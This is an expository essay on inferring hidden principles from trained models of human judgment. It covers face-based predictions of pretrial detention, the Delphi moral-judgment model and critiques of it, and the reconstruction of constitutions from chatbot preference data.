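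In the team's own data, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders after playing to show how much each factor should matter, and could set any slider to equal treatment. They most often chose equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but favored the young and people crossing legally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers toward those choices. Still, both methods indicate that few people would defend a preference based on gender, fitness or status. The results differ on age, since about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly.

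### Which effects people would defend

Nobody asked the participants in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments whether they accepted the three effects. The evidence on equal treatment gives some idea of how they might have answered.

The asymmetry at crossings without a signal is the least likely to be a norm. People give men and large people less benefit of the doubt there, but most say that gender and fitness should not count at all. The asymmetry seems to reflect an influence on their judgments that they don't endorse, even though every prediction about it held.

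People would probably disagree about the criminal. Some might say that a criminal has forfeited part of his claim to protection. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, lists "prioritizing dogs over criminals" among the unethical actions that people suggest. The support for sparing the lawful doesn't show how people would judge the criminal, because that question was about people who break the law in the situation itself, not people with a criminal past.

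The idea that a child is less to blame than an adult for crossing illegally is the best candidate for a tacit norm. Agrawal and colleagues compare it to the legal principle that a person must know an act is wrong to be guilty of a crime, and many people would surely accept it when they heard it. They could do so without favoring the young in general, which Germany's official ethics rules for automated driving forbid. But the experimental results for this effect may run in the wrong direction, so researchers need to run a new experiment before asking people whether they endorse the idea.

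## Judges' jailing decisions and the defendant's face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network on photographs of defendants to predict whom judges would jail before trial. Agrawal and colleagues could list everything their network might respond to because they had chosen its 42 inputs, but there is no such list for a photograph. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore devised a way for ordinary people to work out which facial features drove their network's predictions.

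The decisions came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will spend the wait for trial, usually two to four months, in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk of flight or rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan had 51,751 usable arrests from 2017 to early 2020, each with a frontal mug shot taken by the sheriff's office at booking. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and tested them on 9,604. They set aside another 19,009 until a journal had accepted the article, and the main findings held up on those too.

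### How much the photograph predicts

One model used the charge, the prior record, age and gender. A second, the network, used only the pixels of the mug shot. A weighted average of the two had an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone had an AUC of 0.625. Because 0.5 is chance, the face's share of the predictive signal is

(0.625 − 0.5) ÷ (0.780 − 0.5) = 0.446

By another common measure, R², the two models together explain 11 percent of the variation in judges' decisions and the network alone explains 3 percent, or about 27 percent of that total. This is why the face is said to account for a quarter to nearly half of the predictable variation, though neither model can predict most of the variation. The shares also don't measure what the photograph adds to the written record, because a face reveals gender and approximate age, which the other model already had.

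Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked how much of the network's prediction they could explain with features already known to researchers. They used demographics, skin tone and four impressions that psychologists have studied: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything viewers could sense but not name. These viewers were right only 51.4 percent of the time. Together, these features and the guesses explained 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's prediction, and gender alone explained 19.5 percent.

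Some of the remaining 78 percent is the network's error rather than a discovery about the judges, so a better comparison uses the judges' actual decisions. The known features explained 1.6 percent of the variation in those decisions, the network explained 3.3 percent, and both together explained 3.8 percent. The photograph therefore contains something that the known features miss, but the known features explain about half as much as the network does, more than the 22.3 percent figure suggests.

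### Changing a face to change the prediction

Comparing real mug shots would not reveal which facial features affect the prediction, because any two faces also differ in many irrelevant ways. Computer scientists often use saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. But a map that highlights the jaw doesn't show whether a wider or a narrower jaw raises the predicted chance of detention, and for a feature like age, it highlights almost the whole face.

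Ludwig and Mullainathan instead generated pairs of faces that differed as little as possible except in predicted detention. They first trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing models. One produces synthetic mug shots and the other tries to tell them from real ones, until the synthetic ones look realistic. Each synthetic face G(z) corresponds to a list of numbers z, and small changes to z make small changes to the face. Starting from a random face, the procedure repeatedly applies

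z ← z + α ∇m(G(z))

Here m is the predicted chance of detention, ∇ gives the direction in which changing z raises m fastest, and α is the size of the step. Subtracting the step lowers the prediction. Altering the pixels directly would also change the prediction, but the image would soon stop looking like a face. In one published example, the images at the two ends of the process show recognizably similar men, with predicted detention rates of 13 and 41 percent.

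The researchers first tried this on age, where they knew the right answer. Viewers saw pairs of faces altered to look older or younger, and weren't told what differed. They learned to pick the older face 97.8 percent of the time. When they were asked to describe the difference, 81.5 percent of their answers were about age or hair color.

54 viewers each saw 50 pairs of faces and guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted detention rate. They earned a bonus for correct guesses and learned the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. They then described the differences in their own words, and three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. More than a third of the viewers described the same feature, with words such as "shaved," "cleaner" and "scruffy," and Ludwig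 and Mullainathan call it "well-groomed."

A separate group of 343 online workers rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants rated as better groomed had lower predicted detention, as the viewers' descriptions implied. Two workers' ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, so individuals often disagreed about who looked well-groomed. The test photographs had about 11 ratings each, and averaging them should raise the reliability to roughly 0.64.

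To find a second feature, the researchers had to stop the first, grooming, from showing up again. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming and skin tone, and trained a new network on these matched pairs. Grooming could no longer help distinguish the two outcomes, so the new synthetic pairs differed mainly in other ways. About 22 percent of 52 new viewers described a wider, rounder or fuller face. Independent ratings of real photographs again confirmed that defendants with this feature, "heavy-faced," had a lower predicted risk of detention.

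Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after finding two new features, although the procedure could have continued. Those two and all the known features together explain only 27 percent of the variation in the network's prediction.

### The Rorschach test problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that altered faces could work like a Rorschach inkblot test, in which people's answers may reveal more about them than about the ink. Researchers who study enough pairs of images will eventually think of an explanation, and nobody could then tell whether it came from the network or from their imagination. Agrawal and colleagues took this risk when they sorted the largest residuals by hand and named the principles themselves.

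In the article, outsiders name the difference between the paired images. If many people with no stake in the result describe the same difference, it is less likely to be one person's invention. Their answers also didn't depend much on which images they saw. Among viewers whose pairs were mostly different from those seen by someone who named grooming, 31 percent named it too, compared with 35 percent of all viewers.

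Viewers could agree on a feature the network does not use, though, because people share stereotypes. When guessing who would go to jail, they might all choose the scruffier face whatever the images showed. The feedback during training makes this less likely, and the ratings of real photographs are a stronger check. The people who gave those ratings were not interpreting the altered pairs, so a feature the viewers had only imagined should not have correlated with the network's predictions. But the ratings also show that the viewers had described only a small part of what the network uses. Grooming explains 2.5 percent of the variation in its predictions, and heavy-facedness 3.8 percent.

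Even independent viewers can name only what they have a concept for. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the procedure will miss ideas that people do not yet understand. A successful name may still be approximate, since "well-groomed" could be the nearest everyday term for some mixture of beard, hair and skin.

### How large the differences are

The new features predict both the network's predictions and the judges' actual decisions. The table compares gaps in actual detention rates. The overall detention rate was 23.3 percent.

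| Groups compared, higher detention rate first | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarters of the network's prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| Arrests for violent and nonviolent crimes | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarters of skin tone | 4.3 |

Ludwig and Mullainathan emphasize that the gap in detention rates is larger for both facial features than for whether the alleged crime was violent. This comparison somewhat favors the facial features, because their gaps leave out the middle half of defendants, while the charge gap includes everyone. A difference of one standard deviation goes with a difference in the detention rate of 2.8 percentage points for heavy-facedness, about 2.3 for a violent charge, and 2.0 for grooming. It is still striking that the shape of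 a defendant's face predicts detention about as well as whether the charge is violent.

The evidence is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. Adjusting for demographics, the four psychological impressions and the viewers' guesses hardly changes the link between heavy faces and detention. The same adjustment cuts the link for grooming by about half and leaves it at the edge of statistical significance. These regressions do not adjust for the charge or the criminal record, which judges are supposed to consider. The two features account for only 0.6 percent of the variation in decisions, so they explain little about why a judge jailed any particular person.

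### What could produce the link in court

Judges might respond to a defendant's appearance directly, or to something else they see or hear that correlates with it. They have the police account of the arrest and may hear from prosecutors, defense lawyers and relatives, while the network had none of this information. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the features still predicted detention after adjusting for drug problems, poor mental health and low socioeconomic status. However, apart from an indicator for drug arrests, the adjustments relied on strangers' ratings of the same photographs, which are a poor substitute for knowing, for example, a defendant's income.

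Income matters here because of how the study defines detention. It counts defendants as released if the court let them go without bail or if they posted cash bail within three days. Those who were offered bail but couldn't raise the money count as jailed. If well-groomed people are more likely to have savings, or relatives who will pay, grooming would predict detention even if judges ignored appearance. How much of the pattern this explains is unclear, since judges also choose how high to set bail.

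A laboratory experiment removed these complications. Online participants, about 500 for each facial feature, imagined they were the judge and chose which of two synthetic defendants to jail. They saw each defendant's charge, prior record, and a face that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were more likely to jail defendants with worse records, so they seem to have taken the task seriously. They were also more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced.

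Because the alterations were random, wealth and courtroom behavior can't explain the result. But the effects were small, about 1.3 percentage points for grooming (just short of conventional statistical significance) and 1.9 for heavy faces. The two faces in a pair differed by around four standard deviations on average. In the court data, differences that large would go with detention gaps of roughly 7 points for grooming and 12 for heavy faces. Choosing between two strangers on a screen is too unlike a bail hearing to compare the results directly, but the smaller effects in the experiment give some reason to suspect that much of the link in court has another cause.

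The alterations may also have changed other aspects of the face, and the participants were not judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle whether the relationship is causal. They suggest varying the size of the screens on which judges see defendants by video, or changing how well-groomed defendants are before they enter the courtroom.

### Whether judges were making a mistake

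Even if the face does influence judges, it might be a reasonable guide to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that it is not, and that the influence mostly reflects judicial error. Their argument compares three relationships:

- A rise of one point in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest goes with a rise of 0.61 points in detention.
- A rise of one point in the network's prediction goes with a rise of 0.70 points in detention.
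- Among released defendants, a rise of one point in the network's prediction goes with a rise of 0.61 points in rearrest.

If judges responded to the face only as a sign of risk, the third figure would be 0.70 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.14, but it is only 0.61. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have committed new crimes, so the relationship might be stronger among them. But it would have to be nearly five times as strong to make up the difference, and Ludwig and Mullainathan consider that implausible.

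By the same figures, risk could explain a good part of the pattern. When the network's prediction rises by one point, rearrest rises by 0.61 points. Judges usually respond to each point of risk with 0.61 points of detention, so the added risk would account for 0.61 × 0.61, or 0.37 points, which is more than half of the 0.70 points to be explained. The true share could be smaller, because rearrest also depends on the police, who may react to faces too. It could be larger if faces carry information about who will miss a court date, which the study did not measure. The calculation applies to the network's whole prediction, including gender, rather than to grooming or heavy-facedness in particular.

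"Error" here means a departure from what judges are legally supposed to assess. The network imitates these errors too, so to identify them, the researchers needed a standard from outside the model and data on what defendants did after release.

### What practitioners did and did not know

The article claims that people, including experts, did not already know about the new features, "even if tacitly." The evidence on experts comes from 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked what determines judges' decisions, they mentioned prior records, misunderstandings of the law and judges' limited appreciation of defendants' circumstances. The only aspect of appearance they raised was race. They then made 360 guesses about which defendant in a pair of real mug shots was more likely to go to jail. When asked afterward what about appearance had mattered, a few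 mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

The practitioners' guesses explained 1.65 percent of the variation in the judges' decisions, almost the same as the network's 1.66 percent on those cases. Together the two explained 3.38 percent, which is about the sum, so the practitioners and the network seem to have relied on mostly different information. The practitioners evidently could sense something about judges' reactions to faces that they had not mentioned when asked.

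The claim that the practitioners lacked even tacit knowledge of the two features is harder to defend. Grooming and heavy-facedness together explained 1.31 percent of the variation on these cases, but added only 0.81 percentage points to what the practitioners' guesses already explained. The guesses therefore captured some of the same information, although 360 guesses are too few to say how much. More importantly, the practitioners were predicting other people's decisions, and nobody questioned the judges themselves. A person can respond to a feature without noticing that judges do too, as the laboratory participants apparently did.

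### A hidden influence that is not a norm

It is also unclear how many judges respond to these features, because the network learned from all their decisions pooled together. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues modeled 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, separately in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026). They had no photographs, so their study does not test the findings about faces, but it shows how much magistrates in one county can vary. Small sets of rules fitted most of the magistrates, and the rules differed from one magistrate to another. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent. If judges in Mecklenburg County vary as much, a few who react strongly to appearance could produce the pooled pattern.

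Manchanda and colleagues also reviewed the hearing records for a sample of the rulings that no good simple rule could predict. Every ruling in the sample involved either an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the dataset lacked. Researchers can easily mistake the effect of such missing information for a quirk of the judge.

Suppose, however, that a field experiment removed all these doubts by showing that every judge in the county jails thin-faced defendants more often than heavy-faced ones with identical records, and that none of the judges knows it. The influence would then be real, hidden and shared, like the shoppers' preference for the rightmost stockings.

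It would still not be a standard that the judges hold. When people fall short of their own standards, they recognize it once someone points it out. A judge who overlooked a defendant's history of missed court dates would probably accept that this was a mistake, but a judge who released a thin-faced defendant with a clean record would not think anything had gone wrong, and neither would a colleague. Agreement among the judges wouldn't change this.

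Heavy-facedness is very unlikely to be a norm, since it is hard to imagine how a judge could defend it. Grooming is less clear, because a judge might defend it as a sign of a settled life and so of a defendant who will return to court. Grooming would then be evidence about risk, and whether it deserves any weight would depend on whether it predicts who returns. Researchers could ask judges to decide cases that include altered photographs, then show them pairs in which the record was the same but the face and the decision differed. Judges who wanted to change one decision would be rejecting the face's influence, while those who stood by both would have to explain what about the face justified the difference.

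## Delphi and the attempt to read its moral principles

Ludwig and Mullainathan had to alter faces to find out what their network responded to. Researchers can test a model that works in ordinary language more directly, by giving it a principle and checking whether its answer affirms it. They tried this with Delphi, a model that predicts people's verdicts on everyday situations. The Allen Institute for AI released it as a public demonstration in October 2021. Delphi's answer to "killing a bear" was "it's wrong." The answer changed to "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child" but remained "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child."

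### The Norm Bank

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They took a language model with 11 billion parameters that already did well on commonsense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million items they compiled from five existing datasets.

| Source | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
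| Moral Stories | Stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, compared for how ethical they are | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts labeled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 |

People made far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5 a.m. The researchers turned each rule into several items by presenting the action alone, as a question, or with the situation that prompted it. They also reversed rules, mostly automatically, to create statements that Delphi should reject, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others." Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the study, that the workers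 behind the datasets were mainly educated, white and American.

Delphi gives each situation a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude." When the input is a moral statement, it agrees or disagrees. The table shows its accuracy on held-out items, in percent.

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label out of three | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
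| Correct label, with good and discretionary merged | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Correctly agrees or disagrees with a statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Crowdworkers accept the phrase for a situation | 91.2 | 83.9 | |
| Crowdworkers accept the phrase for a statement | 94.3 | 81.6 | |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize an accuracy of 92.8 percent, which is the average of Delphi's last two scores. For both scores, three workers voted on whether each answer was plausible. This test is more lenient than predicting what someone said, because a person can find more than one answer plausible. The 98 percent is also easier to reach than it looks, because Delphi could often succeed by detecting that a reversed rule labels a kind act as rude.

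These results are dated, because the comparison in the journal version includes no model later than GPT-4, which scored 79.5 percent without examples. Delphi is still a useful test case because it was trained specifically to imitate moral judgments, and other researchers tried to work out which principles it had learned.

### Giving a model a questionnaire

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook. People answer these on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi could answer with only three labels. The researchers therefore wrote several versions of each item and counted how often Delphi's answers favored the principle behind it.

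One item concerns whether an action is right if it is socially accepted. Fraser and colleagues turned each such item into ten inputs. For this one, five inputs tested whether social acceptance makes an action right or wrong, for example "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong," and the other five tested whether it is relevant to moral judgment at all. An answer in favor of the principle earned one point and a neutral answer earned half a point. They scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

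This did not work for the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about concrete statements such as "I am proud of my country's history." Delphi agreed with all of them and disagreed with almost every direct negation, so it would have scored about the same on every principle. Fraser and colleagues added milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history" and "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history," and gave a point for each one that Delphi rejected. The differences between principles in this half therefore come almost entirely from how Delphi handled words like "rarely" and "sometimes." A patriotic person might well agree that they are sometimes ashamed of their country's history, but would lose a point for it.

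The resulting profile looks coherent. Delphi gave the most weight to personal autonomy, then to religion and purity, then to community. It ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty, with loyalty last. On a scale of utilitarian attitudes, it always favored weighing everyone's welfare equally and never favored harming some people for a greater good.

Fraser and colleagues observe that these priorities resemble those of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who provided most of the labels. The match is suggestive, but the evidence is indirect because nobody gave the questionnaires to the annotators themselves, and their politics had to be inferred from surveys of other workers on the same platform. The Delphi team had also updated the model before these tests to prevent racist and sexist answers. An early version answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's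 murder," but the version that Fraser and colleagues tested answered "It's acceptable." Some of the profile may therefore reflect the team's corrections rather than the original annotators.

### When the profile meets particular cases

If the profile captured Delphi's principles, it should predict verdicts on new cases. Fraser and colleagues tested this with dilemmas from earlier psychological research. Because Delphi had rejected harm for a greater good, they expected it to oppose diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers toward one, but it answered "It's ok." It did oppose pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, as well as the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas. People also find pushing the man less acceptable than diverting the streetcar, so on these two cases Delphi imitated people better than its profile would suggest.

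Other predictions failed more clearly. People who care mainly about autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned the acts in all five stories of this kind. It also labeled 11 of 16 mere breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated such breaches 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

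The training data may explain the ketchup result. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social norms of all kinds, because some psychologists deny that morality and convention are clearly distinct. The label "bad" therefore covered both rudeness and cruelty, so Delphi's apparent judgment that odd table manners are immoral may be an artifact of how the researchers combined the labels.

### Verdicts that turn on a word

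Small changes in wording could also reverse Delphi's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues report that it labeled practicing drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 p.m. but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat "in secret" was "cruel," but torturing it "if others don't see it" was "okay." Delphi gave negative verdicts on killing a bear and killing a cute bear, but not on killing an ugly bear. Performing genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. In examples from the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the verdict on spending $15,000 on Christmas presents for one's children was "okay," and it stayed the same for $15 million.

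Delphi is sometimes right to answer differently when the wording changes. Jiang and colleagues paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups and found that Delphi denied the right in 1.3 percent of cases. When they added "should," as in "poor people should have the right to own property," the figure fell to 0.2 percent. They suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. This is plausible, since the version without "should" can be read as a claim about which rights people actually have.

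The drums and cat examples are more troubling because nothing morally relevant changes in them. A questionnaire score is meant to reflect a principle that underlies answers to differently worded items, but if incidental words can flip the answers, the score may largely depend on the wording. For example, on two items that measure the same principle, Delphi scored 10 out of 10 on whether an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but 3.5 on whether it can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has only three items per principle in each half, so a gap of that size on one item would move the score for that half by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

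Delphi also rejected the statements that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and that such an action "may be wrong," although exactly one of these must be true.

Fraser and colleagues averaged over several wordings to reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that their inquiry was not exhaustive. They still describe Delphi's ethical framework as surprisingly consistent, which seems generous. A stronger test would use dozens of items for each principle and check whether scores vary more between principles than within each one.

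### Whether a pooled verdict is a moral standard

Talat, Blix and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. An average of moral judgments usually reflects the majority view, which can be wrong. For example, most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce that prejudice.

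Talat and colleagues also argue that moral views change through debate, as people challenge norms and hold one another responsible. Nobody has to answer for a verdict that a model assembles from thousands of crowdworkers' judgments, though each crowdworker can answer for their own. They also think that anything that issues verdicts on what people do is prescribing how they ought to act, although the Delphi team described the model as purely descriptive.

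In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that "people think abandoning babies is bad" is a factual claim, unlike "abandoning babies is bad." They want people to read Delphi's answers the way they read the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that anyone should follow the majority, and they warn against using Delphi for moral advice. They also reject the argument that conflicting judgments are useless for building a consistent theory. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

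The reply about conflicting judgments is convincing, but the comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey reports who answered and how many took each side, whereas Delphi answered "it's wrong" whether nearly everyone agreed or only a narrow majority did. The team also used Delphi's verdicts to steer a story-writing program toward more moral plots, which treats them as a standard and not just a description.

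Even as a description of people's moral views, Delphi needed more evidence. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the published version of their critique, that a new way of measuring those views should be checked against established ones, such as surveys and behavioral experiments. Held-out items from the Norm Bank can't provide that check because they come from the same workers and templates as the training data. The pooled verdicts may also fit a standard that none of the workers holds, as with the magazine's dozen editors.

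### Adding principles from outside

The journal version presents a hybrid system that combines Delphi with ten explicit principles, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of the morality that most thoughtful people implicitly use. The system processes an action such as "mass genocide for greater good" as follows.

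1. It rephrases the description, splits it into parts, such as the genocide and the greater good, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part.
2. A second language model infers likely causes and effects of the action. Simple rules search these for terms linked to Gert's principles and add further verdicts.
3. The system marks pairs of verdicts that contradict each other, drops the verdicts that cause the most conflict, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

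Delphi by itself labeled this example neutral, while the hybrid labeled it bad. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged inputs that were difficult for Delphi, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank items.

A reader can trace which principle influenced the hybrid's answer, which is impossible with Delphi alone. But the researchers took the principles from a philosopher instead of extracting them from Delphi or its data. More than three years after the first release, they wrote that "the rules that govern human moral judgement are still largely mysterious."

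### What has changed in newer models

Recent language models are much less sensitive to trivial changes of wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Every model reached the same verdict on at least nine pairs, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a larger study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), found something similar. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 nearly 3,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models changed their verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of conflicts when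 given the same text again.

The way someone tells the story still affects the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the conflicts retold from another point of view or without the forum's jargon, 24.3 percent of verdicts changed. The form of the request mattered even more. When they varied it, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, agreement between the different ways of asking was only 67.6 percent. That test probably overstates the instability for typical conflicts, because its sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, including "no one at fault," the least stable verdict. Still, a principle inferred from one way of asking may not hold under another.

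A model's answers to questionnaires about abstract principles also may not predict its verdicts on concrete cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that researchers can detect categories such as care and fairness in a model's internal activity, but the principles a model endorses can differ from its judgments of particular cases. Delphi's answers about the streetcar showed the same mismatch.

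A consistent principle in a current chatbot would be weaker evidence about human norms than one in Delphi. Delphi was trained to reproduce the judgments of a particular, if poorly described, group of people. Developers train chatbots on text from many sources and then deliberately shape their answers, so a stable principle could come from the developer's guidelines.

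## Principles that language models infer from crowd preferences

The researchers who questioned Delphi had to supply the principles themselves and check whether the model affirmed them. A language model can also read people's recorded choices and propose principles that would explain them. These choices come from preference data, in which people pick the better of two chatbot answers, usually without giving a reason. Developers use this data to train and rank chatbots, so it matters which qualities people favor when they choose.

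Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out a method for finding such principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for the constitution c that maximizes

agreement(p, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

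Here p stands for the choices people made, p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c, and agreement for the share of pairs on which the two match.

### From choices to a constitution

The method has five steps.

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and which one the person chose, and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output." A second prompt asks for rules that would pick out bad answers, because one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
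2. Another model converts each rule into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm groups rules with similar numbers.
3. The method keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair. It votes for the first answer or the second, or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. The method drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs or that don't help to predict the choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

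A language model then receives the finished constitution and predicts which answer people chose in each pair.

### Rules planted in the data

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the rules behind the choices. They used three datasets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the choices, averaged over six runs.

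| Planted rules | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes in pets, colors and ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| Prefer false, useless and rude answers | 0% | 84.4% |

The scores come from the same 30 pairs that the method used to find the constitutions, so they don't measure agreement on new cases. When the researchers picked rules at random instead of testing them, agreement on the arbitrary tastes fell to 51.7 percent, which suggests that many of the model's first guesses were wrong.

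The best constitution for the arbitrary tastes favored cats, lemon ice cream and the color blue, although Findeis and colleagues describe the planted color rule as green over blue. A judge following this constitution matched 29 of the 30 choices, which would hardly be possible if the ten color choices had favored green. The data almost certainly favored blue, so the method seems to have recovered a rule that its developers described in reverse.

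Under the worst constitution for the same data, the judge had to prefer "stability and confidence in clothing choice" and a "tangy treat." The texts recommending a blue T-shirt had presumably mentioned stability and confidence. The real rules were very simple, yet the constitution contained these proxies for blue and lemon.

### Real choices

AlpacaEval is a set of 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. In each run, Findeis and colleagues derived a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice on 68.5 percent of test pairs with the constitution and on 72.6 percent without one. Since GPT-4o already agreed with the crowd on most pairs without a constitution, the 68.5 percent is little evidence that the constitution's principles contain the crowd's criteria.

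The researchers therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o matched only 26.9 percent without a constitution and 66.4 percent with one. The constitutions clearly affected the model's choices, but they may have conveyed only that the worse answer wins. Inverting the verdicts of the judge without a constitution would have scored 72.3 percent. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can push a model into an "opposite persona," so that it also reverses its judgment on matters the principles don't mention.

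Another experiment used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,396 people from many countries compared chatbots. People born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high. The method derived constitutions from 30 pairs in which they chose it over another model, and these constitutions mostly favored concise answers. They matched 77.2 percent of the choices, compared with 58.3 percent for GPT-4o alone. But because Mistral-7B was the chosen model in every pair, any rule that described its style would have matched the choices well, regardless of who made them. To learn what was distinctive about this region's preferences, the researchers would also need constitutions derived from the choices of people elsewhere who preferred Mistral-7B.

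### Discoverer, annotator and executor

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) therefore separates three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator applies each principle to each pair and votes for answer A, answer B or "not applicable." The executor predicts the person's choice, either by combining the votes under a fixed rule or by reading the principles and judging the pair directly.

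They use four measures. The examples in the table assume 200 pairs.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a principle | Share of pairs on which the annotator finds it applicable | It applies to 40 pairs: 20% |
| Accuracy of a principle | Share of those pairs on which its vote matches the person's choice | It matches on 28 of the 40: 70% |
| Reconstruction accuracy of an executor | Share of all pairs on which its prediction matches the person's choice | It matches on 130 pairs: 65% |
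| Agreement between executors | Share of all pairs on which two executors make the same prediction, right or wrong | They coincide on 150 pairs: 75% |

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A says about six minutes. Answer B gives five numbered steps and several tips, but says 15 minutes. A constitution has three principles.

| Principle: prefer the answer that | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
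|---|---|---|
| Gives correct information | 70% | A |
| Gives more detail | 62% | B |
| Uses numbered steps | 60% | B |

Either choice is consistent with the three principles. A majority vote chooses B by two votes to one, while a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, chooses A. A language-model judge would probably choose A too, using information that isn't in the constitution, namely that a hard yolk defeats the purpose.

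Clifford and colleagues compared executors in 18 configurations, pairing each of six language models with AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Each constitution had up to 30 principles. The table shows average results on held-out pairs before and after the researchers refined the principles.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with language-model judge, original | Agreement with language-model judge, refined |
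|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
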